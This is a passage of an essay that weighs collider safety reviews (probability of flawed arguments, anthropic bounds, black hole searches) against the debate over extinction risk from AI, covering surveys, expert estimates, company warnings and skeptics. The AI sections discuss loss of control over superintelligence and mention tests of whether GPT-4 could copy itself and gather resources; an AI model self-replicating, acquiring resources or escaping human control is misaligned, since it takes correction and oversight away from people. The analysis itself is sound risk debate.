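They worked through an example with invented numbers. Suppose a review puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, we think a disaster is still unlikely, also at 1 in 1,000. The first part of the formula is then about one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the review's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the reviewers made a mistake.

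The formula applies to any safety argument, including one about AI, but it matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. If a review put the risk at 10%, a small chance of error would hardly change that estimate.

Ord and colleagues divided the possible mistakes into three kinds and gave examples of each:

- **Theory.** In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which also heats the planet.
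- **Model.** In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

They then looked for error rates. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong 1–2% of the time when they give patients drugs. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Based on figures like these, they thought it reasonable to assume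 a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per simple calculation.

The supernova argument that Dar and colleagues made for RHIC has around 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing, which is more than a million times the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year that it was meant to place on the risk of disaster.

Ord and colleagues asked what someone would have to believe to accept the LHC's risk. Suppose, again for illustration, that the limit is 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, which they considered generous, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a number that low without a substantial argument. They wanted an interdisciplinary group to look at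 the question before the LHC started, but expected CERN to go ahead without one.

### What follows from a flaw

The formula is elementary probability, so any reasonable objection is to the error rates put into it. Most of these rates come from medicine, and most mistakes in published work do not overturn the conclusion. Ord and colleagues acknowledged that physicists might make fewer errors. The LHC papers also received far more hostile attention than an ordinary article does.

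If three arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a billion. Giddings and Mangano's safety case has three layers of argument, which concern evaporation, electric charge and the survival of old stars.

However, these three arguments are not fully independent. The first two rely on much the same quantum theory, and the same two people put all three together. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that undermines all the arguments, the chance that they all fail is at least that high, however many there are. Plaga had been looking for such a mistake when he proposed his black hole that stops growing.

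The answer depends more on the other unknown, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, than on the error rates. In every row of the table below, the review's estimate of the risk is one in a billion, and the chance that the review is flawed is 1 in 1,000. All the numbers are illustrative, and only the second row is the example from *Probing the Improbable*.

| Chance of disaster if the review is flawed | Overall chance of disaster | Expected deaths |
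|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 | 650,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million | 13 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 6.5 |

A flaw in a safety argument only returns us to what we would have believed without the argument, and does not make a disaster likely. For a black hole to destroy the Earth, a long chain of conditions would still have to hold, from extra dimensions of the right kind to a hole slow enough to stay in the Earth. If the chain had five steps, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance, the chance of all five would be 1 in 100,000, well under the 0.15% that Ord and colleagues thought too bold to assume.

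They could answer that the steps may be connected, and that our beliefs about each one come from the same physics we are supposing might be wrong. That is true, so nobody can calculate this number the way one can count cosmic rays. But the record of collider reviews is mildly reassuring. Critics found real mistakes in them, and the conclusion that the machine was safe still held each time somebody repaired the argument.

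*Probing the Improbable* also addresses the worry that its reasoning would prohibit everything, even dropping a pencil. No one has described a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. For the LHC, however, physicists had published the first step of a mechanism that could cause a disaster. Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the review's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% would raise the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

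### What survivors can learn from surviving

One mistake Ord and colleagues cited was ignoring the anthropic shadow, which weakens the Brookhaven panel's argument about the vacuum. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone able to ask about the risk would live in a region that had been extremely lucky.

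They looked for evidence that does not have this bias. For black holes and strangelets, they considered objects whose destruction would probably not have harmed us. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into either, and astronomers can see stars more than ten billion years old.

Vacuum decay needed a different approach, because a bubble spreading at the speed of light would arrive at the same moment as the first sight of it. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation:

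1. Suppose vacuum decay hits any given region once every *τ* years on average. The chance that a region survives for a time *t* is then e^(−*t*/*τ*), which shrinks quickly once *t* is longer than *τ*.
2. If *τ* were short, few regions would last long enough to form planets late in the history of the universe. Most observers would live on planets that formed early.
3. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late compared with estimates of when other habitable planets formed.
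4. So late a date would be a strange coincidence unless *τ* was long. They concluded with 95% confidence that it is more than 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9% confidence that it is more than 1.1 billion.

This limits such natural catastrophes to about one per billion years. They read the Brookhaven review as showing that nature would trigger them at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator. Dividing by a thousand gives an upper limit of 10⁻¹² a year on the risk from accelerators.

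Adrian Kent challenged the first version within days, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005). He argued that a roaming black hole or an asteroid can destroy a planet only once the planet exists, so we can't infer when surviving planets formed from the rate of such events. He also argued that the panel's most cautious assumptions supported only a factor of ten rather than a thousand, which would weaken the limit to 10⁻¹⁰. He disputed that a man-made risk of 10⁻¹² was "reassuringly small", because the risk of killing everyone that he would accept was at least a thousand times lower.

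Kent withdrew the comment two days later, on the same date as Tegmark and Bostrom's revised paper. In it, they thank him for spotting loopholes and address his main objection by using the formation date only for vacuum decay, which would wipe out a region whether or not its planets had formed. They kept the factor of a thousand but stated it as an assumption, so the limit of 10⁻¹² is only as reliable as the panel's judgement about which natural collisions resemble RHIC's.

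Ord and colleagues used this episode to show that RHIC had run for five years on a flawed safety report. The flaw mainly affected the part about the vacuum, and correcting it still left a very low upper limit on the risk. Tegmark and Bostrom warned that their method does not cover dangers that arise only with a new technology, such as engineered microbes. The method works for colliders because similar collisions have always occurred in nature.

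### Would a strict rule ban physics?

In July 2008 somebody at a conference on global catastrophic risks proposed a rule for dangerous experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the risks of AI, thought it amounted to forbidding physicists to create any situation that does not already occur in nature. In *Should We Ban Physics?* (2008), he explained what this would mean. A physicist could weigh a rock but could not purify radium, or even X-ray the rock without showing that identical X-rays hit rocks all the time. The LHC would fail because its collisions resemble those of cosmic rays but are not exactly the same. (The person who made the proposal denied that it went so far.)

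Following the rule would mean losing much more than one experiment. Marie Curie died of an illness caused by the radioactive substances she had learned to isolate, and she could have avoided it only by being too frightened to touch anything new. Radiation therapy has since saved far more people than her work harmed. If people had always followed the rule, there would have been no industrial revolution.

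Yudkowsky did not think this settled the matter. To make the strongest case he could for a ban, he imagined every possible universe, each with its own laws of physics. He reasoned that in some of them, intelligent creatures would accidentally destroy their world in an experiment that looked harmless. He then asked whether more species would survive in the long run if they went ahead with physics or if they waited until they had made themselves intelligent enough to calculate without error. He did not think the answer was clear-cut, and left the question open.

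One reader replied that laws of physics with a hidden trap that only an experimenter could set off would have to be more complicated than laws without one, so such universes should be rare. Another preferred to weigh the value of what the LHC might teach us against the chance of disaster. Using made-up figures, he concluded that the experiment was justified if that chance was below 1 in 10,000, and that multiplying the probabilities of the steps needed for a black hole to consume the Earth gave a much smaller number. He admitted that the hard part was estimating the risk from dangers nobody had thought of.

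In *Unknown unknowns*, the philosopher Robert Crease (2016) answered an article by Peter Reynosa, a poet and painter from San Francisco, who had argued that the LHC might destroy the world in some way that nobody could foresee. Reynosa took the phrase "unknown unknowns" from Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, who had used it in 2002 when a reporter asked for evidence that Iraq might give terrorists weapons of mass destruction. Crease called the argument a fallacy in both cases because it treats a lack of evidence as a reason to act. The same reasoning could be used to ban vaccines or even poetry, since somebody could invent a theory in which poems drive people to murder.

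Crease also distinguished two kinds of probability. The odds in a lottery or the death rate at a given age rest on sound principles and records of what has happened. The chance that a collider makes a deadly strangelet rests on assumptions that may be false, and there is no record to check it against. He thought it would be folly to act on the second kind. Kapusta had similarly argued that somebody eventually wins a lottery, but RHIC could run forever without destroying the Earth, because the "1 in 5 million" reflects doubt about what the laws of nature are.

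Crease is right about Reynosa, who named no mechanism. But Crease's rule is too broad. The first time anyone does something, there are no records of it, so a decision to go ahead also relies on a judgement of the second kind. And Ord and colleagues had counts of how often people get things wrong, though from other fields, so the point that reviewers sometimes make mistakes is not an appeal to the unknown.

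### What the collisions have shown

When the LHC stopped in June 2026, it had delivered a little over half of the 10¹⁷ collisions per detector that the LSAG had planned for, without destroying the Earth. This is only limited evidence of safety. If the whole programme had carried a one in a million risk of disaster, we would have had a 99.9999% chance of surviving it, compared with 100% if there had been no risk. Survival can hardly distinguish between the two, and it can rule out only a risk so large that disaster was likely. Nobody would have been left to record a disaster, either. Survival so far also doesn't rule out a slow-growing black hole already inside the Earth.

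The detectors provide better evidence, because physicists would be alive to read either result. If gravity became strong at these energies, collisions should sometimes produce black holes that burst at once into a spray of particles. The ATLAS and CMS collaborations, which run the LHC's two general-purpose detectors, have looked for such bursts since the collider's early years and found none.

*A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons* (2026) gives the CMS Collaboration's latest results, based on collisions recorded from 2016 to 2018. With 95% confidence, it excludes semiclassical black holes, those heavy enough for existing theory to describe, with masses below 8.4 to 11.4 TeV, depending on the model. (Physicists give the masses of particles in units of energy.) In a summary for CMS, Muhammad Ansar Iqbal reported that for many scenarios the results rule out more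 than two extra dimensions. That leaves one or two extra dimensions, the cases in which Giddings and Mangano had found that a stable black hole could consume the Earth before the Sun dies.

ATLAS has searched for lighter black holes, called quantum black holes, which would form close to the energy at which gravity becomes strong. Theory is unreliable there, and they might decay into just a couple of particles. In *Search for quantum black holes in lepton+jet final states* (2026), the ATLAS Collaboration looked for an electron or a muon (its heavier relative) produced together with a jet of other particles. It used data from 2022 to 2024, when the collision energy had risen from 13 to 13.6 TeV. That small increase should have made the heaviest of these black holes up to ten times as common. ATLAS found no significant excess and excluded quantum black holes with masses up to 9.4 TeV in some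 models. Plaga had complained in 2008 that the reviewers ignored black holes too light for theory to handle. The search is relevant to his complaint only for black holes that decay in the expected way.

Both searches were for black holes that decay, so they would miss the stable kind that people feared. A stable, neutral black hole would leave the detector unseen, and the only sign of it would be an imbalance in the momentum of the visible particles. Physicists have also searched for this imbalance, because particles of gravity escaping into extra dimensions would cause it. These searches do not rely on Hawking radiation. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, used their results for a lower limit of 3.5 TeV on the Planck mass, the energy at which gravity becomes strong.

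They also assumed that, at least with two extra dimensions, existing theory can describe a black hole only if its mass is at least five times the Planck mass. For a Planck mass of 3.5 TeV, that is 17.5 TeV, more than the total energy of an LHC collision. Giddings and Mangano had required only three times the Planck mass, or 10.5 TeV, so the LHC might still be able to produce black holes. But the data make this first step towards disaster less likely than it seemed in 2008. In Ord and colleagues' formula, they lower the chance of disaster even if the safety review was flawed, and they do this much better than eighteen years of survival can.

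The useful data on strangelets came from ALICE, the detector built to study collisions of heavy nuclei. The LSAG's limit depended on how often such collisions produce particles containing several strange quarks. According to CERN's public summary, *The safety of the LHC*, the first data from heavy-nucleus collisions confirmed the main ingredients of that calculation. These data tested the reviewers' reasoning, which could have failed the test without harming anyone.

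More results should follow even while the collider is off. In April 2026, Pacey reported in *ATLAS & CMS* that the two collaborations were still finishing their analysis of the 13 TeV data and had only begun analyzing the 13.6 TeV data. The CMS search for black holes used a little over a quarter of the data now available from each detector, and the ATLAS search used about a third.

### A collider seven times as powerful

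CERN's Scientific Policy Committee had wanted more work done before anyone applied the white dwarf argument to much more powerful machines. Sokolov and Pshirkov did some of that work for the Future Circular Collider, a proposed 100 TeV machine. Like Giddings and Mangano, they assumed that black holes never evaporate, and asked whether the stars alone could show that the machine was safe.

They concentrated on two extra dimensions. With more than two, a black hole would again grow too slowly to matter, and with only one, the theory has to be finely tuned for a black hole to be dangerous. With two, the Earth might last only a few hundred thousand years.

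They also found that Giddings and Mangano had treated every black hole as if it had the lowest possible mass, which undercounts the ones slow enough to stay in the Earth. At 100 TeV, this simplification would miss 30% to 50% of them. It was the sort of error Ord and colleagues had in mind, and it had gone unnoticed for eight years, but it was harmless because the case for the LHC's safety did not depend on how many black holes the Earth would trap.

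The results for the new collider depend on whether a black hole keeps its electric charge. If it does, a white dwarf would stop it whatever its speed. Cosmic rays would have filled white dwarfs with such black holes, destroying the stars within 40,000 years, if more than about 1 in 70,000 of the most energetic cosmic rays are protons. Observations show that the share is far higher. Sokolov and Pshirkov therefore excluded stable charged black holes completely.

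For neutral ones, they could exclude only theories in which the Planck mass is below 7.3 TeV. Above that, cosmic rays could still make black holes, but the black holes would be too heavy and too fast for a white dwarf to stop. The new collider could make black holes up to a Planck mass of about 14 TeV, so old white dwarfs are no evidence that it would be safe if the Planck mass is between 7.3 and 14 TeV. Even the 7.3 TeV limit is a little optimistic if it rests on a single star. At that Planck mass, a white dwarf should have trapped an average of one black hole in a billion years, which leaves about a 37% chance that it trapped none, as in the Moon argument that Kent criticised. Counting several old white dwarfs would lower that chance.

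Neutron stars gave weaker limits than white dwarfs because the black holes would again have to form elsewhere and travel to the star. The limits ranged from 4.1 to 5.4 TeV, depending on what share of cosmic rays are protons.

This does not mean that a 100 TeV collider would be dangerous. The gap matters only if black holes do not evaporate, and Sokolov and Pshirkov themselves called evaporation an inevitable consequence of quantum theory. But a reviewer who wanted to rely only on evidence from stars, as CERN could for the LHC, would not yet have enough.

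They suggested observations that could supply it. Astronomers might find old neutron stars in the dense gas near the centre of our galaxy, where cosmic rays would produce more black holes, or determine more precisely what the most energetic cosmic rays are made of. Neutrinos would be especially useful because magnetic fields do not deflect them. If enough neutrinos reach the Earth with energies above 100,000 TeV, they must also be hitting neutron stars, and the survival of those stars would become strong evidence. In 2016 nobody had detected a neutrino from space with even a tenth of that energy. One above the threshold has since struck the detector in the Mediterranean, but a single particle is too few to show how many there are.

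## Where experts stand on the collider and on AI extinction

People on both sides of the argument about AI cite the LHC, as in one exchange on the writer Mark Slouka's Substack newsletter. Slouka used the collider to criticize the people building AI, asking how small a risk to the whole world has to be before anyone may take it, and who decides. A reader replied that the collider's experts had been right.

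### A false alarm or an example to follow

Writers were already citing fears about the LHC as a false alarm before the current debate about AI. Soon after physicists confirmed they had found the Higgs boson, Project Syndicate's *Apocalypse Not Now* grouped the black hole scare with the Y2K computer bug and the Mayan calendar.

Two skeptics who made this kind of argument about AI in September 2026 chose other examples. Marie Boran, in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026), a column for the Irish site TechCentral, listed "grey goo" (tiny self-copying machines that eat all life) and genetically modified "Frankenfoods". The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, quoted a Cold War prediction by Hans Morgenthau, a prominent scholar of international relations, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably"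 towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it.

The LHC would have been a better example for them than Frankenfoods, which few people expected to end the world. But physicists could explain before the LHC started why that alarm was false, using evidence from cosmic rays and old stars that does not apply to AI. Lists like these are also biased, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of extinction. Boran herself conceded one difference, that the loudest alarms about AI come from the people who build it.

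Other people cite past risk assessments in physics as an example for AI companies to follow. AI Impacts compared the RHIC reviews with the situation in AI and pointed out that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction. Max Tegmark, who wrote about collider risks with Nick Bostrom in 2005, wants AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. PC Gamer reported that he calls this number the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton and the first atomic bomb test. The name is awkward because Compton's figure of three in a million almost certainly did not come from a calculation.

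In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström also compared AI with the atomic bomb. The physicists who studied whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere thought this very unlikely, but ended their report by calling for further work. OpenAI wrote something similar in 2023 about whether its model GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, and then released the model. Häggström argued that developers should have to show convincingly that a system's risk is small before they release it. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, likewise wanted very strong evidence before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about.

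CERN is a better example here than the bomb because it published its safety case, so outsiders could criticize the argument. But CERN had nearly finished the collider by then, so a company that followed its example exactly would publish a safety case only after spending most of the money.

### Leben's wager

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), the philosopher Derek Leben used the LHC to introduce the question of how likely AI must be to destroy humanity before that risk outweighs every benefit. He borrowed his method from Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that any chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God the best bet. By the same reasoning, if human extinction is an infinite loss, any chance of it should outweigh every finite benefit.

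That would rule out almost everything, so Leben added a plausibility threshold, below which a risk does not count. He thought that the risk from Rössler's black hole might fall below it and that the risk from AI could exceed it. But he did not conclude that people should refuse to build AI, because he also found it plausible that humanity could die out for lack of a superintelligence that would have saved it. He let the two infinite losses cancel, which left only the ordinary benefits of AI, such as an end to poverty and disease.

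Cancelling the infinite losses against each other does not work, because a 50% chance of extinction from AI would then weigh no more than a 1% chance of extinction without it. If the loss is enormous but finite, the answer depends on which danger is greater and how soon it would come. Asteroids, at least, give little reason to hurry, because by the figures Kent used, the chance that one ends humanity in the next ten years is at most about one in ten million.

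Leben's threshold is more useful, but he gave no number for it. He distinguished the two cases by how experts had responded. Scientists had largely dismissed Rössler's warning, while several research groups had put millions of dollars into studying the dangers of AI. His distinction therefore depends on the experts' judgement being sound.

### The collider critics who also warn about AI

Several people who wrote critically about collider risks are also known for their warnings about AI. Bostrom wrote about the dangers of AI in 2004, before his collider paper with Tegmark, and published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked in 2008 whether a strict safety rule would ban physics, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares.

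Bostrom questioned the reasoning behind the safety reviews and Yudkowsky asked how strict the rules should be, but neither predicted that the LHC would destroy the Earth, so it would be unfair to accuse them of an earlier false alarm. The Earth's survival does count against Wagner, who gave the disaster a 50% chance.

People who spend their careers thinking about extinction are probably quicker than others to find a new threat plausible, so their alarm is weaker evidence than that of someone who started out unconcerned.

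One such person is the British mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Until recently he worried about climate change instead, and his main argument against the danger from AI was that an AI would need to want something before it could want to kill us. He now thinks his old objections were the first ones that come to mind, and that people who have studied the subject answered them long ago. He says he is no expert and remains too uncertain to argue for any particular position, but he has joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman. Right after winning a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research.

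### What AI researchers expect

Nearly all the physicists who knew the relevant theory accepted CERN's conclusion, and the few dissenters mostly came from outside particle physics. AI researchers have never agreed to that extent. In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people, including Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

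Later that year AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the question's wording, 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

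Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part in AI Impacts' survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that he thought many of the questions took the danger for granted. The organisers replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they had asked about extinction in four different ways, and that the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. No single phrase can have produced the result, but only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited answered, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

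The wording also combines extinction and disempowerment, so the 5% is not an estimate of extinction alone. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026) mocked a similar phrase by asking what could be as bad as extinction.

Researchers sound less worried when they can name their own concerns. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers were most worried about existential risk, which did not make the top ten concerns. This is compatible with the other survey, because somebody can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about harm it is doing now.

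Newer surveys have not replaced the one from 2023. Attendees at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a median answer of 40–60% beforehand, but they had chosen to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Models learn from what people have written, so these are far from 241 independent opinions. For human answers to compare with the models', the paper still used the 2023 survey.

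Figures from well-known individuals vary more than those from the models. The table gives figures from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and, for Bengio, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

| Person | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom" from AI | 99.99% |
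| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Yoshua Bengio, in 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes human extinction | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "Doom" from AI | Much less likely than nuclear holocaust |

Some of these people disagree less than it seems from their numbers, because they are not all estimating the same thing. But LeCun and Yampolskiy, who both work in the field, plainly disagree about whether the danger is serious at all.

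### Warnings from inside the companies

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI under control, publicly backed him and added that the company still had no plan for controlling a superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expected people to lose control permanently if they built a superintelligence without better safeguards.

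Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had given essentially the same warning at least four times since 2023. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that safety had come second to "shiny products", in a post that drew 6.1 million views. So the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that researchers had discovered a new danger. But over the previous year AI had become much better at working on its own, hacking and speeding up AI research, which gave people a reason to take an old warning more seriously.

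Employees and heads of AI companies had also begun asking for restraint. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed outside testing and a government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause.

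CERN's leaders never asked anyone to slow down the LHC.

### What the skeptics say

Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist, responded to the 2023 statement within about a week. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter in his newsletter, he wrote that he could not see how AI could lead to human extinction. He thought the fears resembled earlier moral panics, such as the belief that lifts caused brain fever. But he respected some of the people who disagreed with him, and he promised to talk to them and keep an open mind.

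In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that AI might pose a risk of extinction but denied that reducing it should be the first priority. They expected people to misuse AI to do great harm long before an AI did so by itself. They argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, company leaders should shut down their data centres at once, and that if the danger was still far off, other problems were more urgent. They believed that most signatories thought it was far off.

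That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but it no longer fits the people giving the loudest warnings. Coxon wrote that AI's builders believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years. Companies that accept such estimates have to explain why they are still building. Calls for everyone to slow down together are a partial explanation, since a company that stopped alone might fall behind.

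Other skeptics think the companies cannot build what they describe. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, complained that predictions of imminent doom had given AI companies far more power than they deserved. But he also wrote that even ten or twenty years would not be long to prepare, so he disagrees with the people he criticises mainly about timing. Cal Newport went further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. If he is right, those two companies cannot cause the feared disaster in that way. But his claim is also a prediction about future technology, and it needs evidence as much as Hubinger's does.

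In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi (2025) disputed each of the three steps he identified in the argument for AI extinction: AI rapidly improves itself, this produces superintelligence, and the superintelligence has goals that prove deadly. CERN's defenders had treated the black hole fear in much the same way, as an argument that fails if any step is wrong.

### Who gains from a warning

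Johnson pointed out that collider physicists had an obvious interest in reassuring people. AI developers who warn about extinction seem to speak against their own interests. A comparable statement about the collider would have been the director of CERN announcing a 10% chance of a black hole. Courts and historians usually give more weight to such statements than to ones that benefit the speaker.

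Many skeptics reply that the warnings do benefit the companies. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) suggested that alarm can help sell AI, because a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that companies use people's taste for horror stories to gain attention. Benthall noted that the September warnings came as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. According to Axios, Anthropic's sale could value the company at $2 trillion.

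A related charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. Lazar and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the rules industry leaders wanted would strengthen those leaders' own power. According to the December 2026 Axios report *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Large companies can usually afford compulsory testing more easily than small ones, so this criticism of the plan is plausible. The danger could still be real, since companies can exploit real risks.

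The charge of hype is weaker against individuals. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon left Anthropic. Bengio and Gowers are academics. Ball himself thought that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. Investors also may not like to hear that a company has no plan for controlling its product.

An AI company's motives are therefore a poor guide to whether its claims are true, and a worse one than physicists' motives seemed to be at CERN. A physicist who wanted the LHC to run had reason only to call it safe, whereas an AI company can gain both from frightening people about future systems and from reassuring them about the one it is selling.

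### Who can judge, and what 10% means

Ball objected to the assumption that the people making AI must know best. He argued that winning a Nobel Prize did not make Hinton an authority on everything, since cognitive scientists reject Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness. In a later essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball cited the linguist Emily Bender, who criticised how news media were deciding who counted as an expert.

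Building a machine and predicting its effect on humanity are different skills. The engineers who made the LHC's magnets had no special knowledge of black holes. CERN could turn to others who did, because specialists had already studied the parts of the question. Theorists knew about gravity, and astronomers knew the ages of white dwarfs. Specialists can judge some parts of the AI question too. Biologists, for example, can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon. But nobody has experience of a system more capable than all humans, as AI Impacts noted, so no profession has a record of predicting what one would do. This limits skeptics such as Ng and LeCun, who are also AI researchers, as much as it limits the people giving the warnings.

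Hinton, who gives a probability of AI extinction himself, told CNN that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess". Anybody could at least check the steps behind the bounds on the risk from RHIC, but a researcher who answers 10% for AI is reporting how worried he or she is, and another with the same information may answer 1%. Mueller added that such forecasts are hard to refute. If everyone is still alive in ten years, a person who gave extinction a 10% chance can say that survival was always more likely.

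Rough guesses can still matter when they are this high. The 2023 median was 5%, and researchers would have to be overestimating the risk about 17,000-fold for the true figure to be below the three in a million that Compton reportedly accepted. They could be that wrong, since people have no reliable feeling for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. But a skeptic has to argue that the error is that large, not just point out that the estimates are guesses.

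AI researchers have rarely named a level of extinction risk they would accept. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote that his limit might be as high as 2% if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. AI Impacts calculated that a 2% risk amounts to about 160 million expected deaths. Häggström pointed out that the risk would accumulate if such a limit were applied to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be gone after 35 of them.

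## The evidence behind each fear, and who has reviewed it

CERN's reviewers could judge the risk without asking physicists how worried they were, because cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes of collisions on the Earth alone. A similar argument about AI would need past cases at least as powerful as the system people fear. There would have to be enough of them for a disaster to have shown up, and someone would have to survive a disaster to notice it.

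Human evolution is the obvious candidate, but it isn't reassuring, since humans have driven many less intelligent species extinct. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that intelligence does not decide such cases. When plants spread across the land in the Late Devonian period, they changed the atmosphere and probably helped kill three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. According to the essay, one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and AI does none of these because people supply its chips and electricity.

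The example of plants offers little comfort, because they caused a mass extinction without any intelligence, as a side effect of growing. Many people fear that a superintelligence would kill humans in much the same way, while pursuing something else. But human evolution is weak evidence for either side, because it is a single case and early humans, unlike AI systems, were not trained to be useful to another species.

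Corporations seem a more promising comparison, but humanity's survival of many thousands of them doesn't show that advanced AI would be safe. A large company can do things that no individual can, and it sometimes pursues profit at everyone else's expense. However, it consists of people, who think at human speed, need the same air and food as everyone else, and can refuse an order or call the police. Using companies as evidence that AI is safe is like using collisions at far lower energies as evidence that the collider is safe.

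Existing AI models have the same limitation. The Brookhaven panel could count low-energy collisions as evidence of safety because it thought they were more likely to make strangelets, whereas people fear AI more as it becomes more capable. Astronomy also offers no evidence about AI like the evidence Giddings and Mangano took from the survival of old white dwarfs. Physicists know roughly how many cosmic rays have hit those stars, but nobody knows whether anyone elsewhere in the universe has ever built a superintelligence.

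### What theory can predict

Most of the collider disasters required well-tested physics to fail. A black hole would have had to break quantum rules to last long enough to do harm, and a strangelet would have had to survive the heat of the collision. (Vacuum decay is the exception. Known physics does not exclude it, so the reviewers relied on the cosmic-ray count.)

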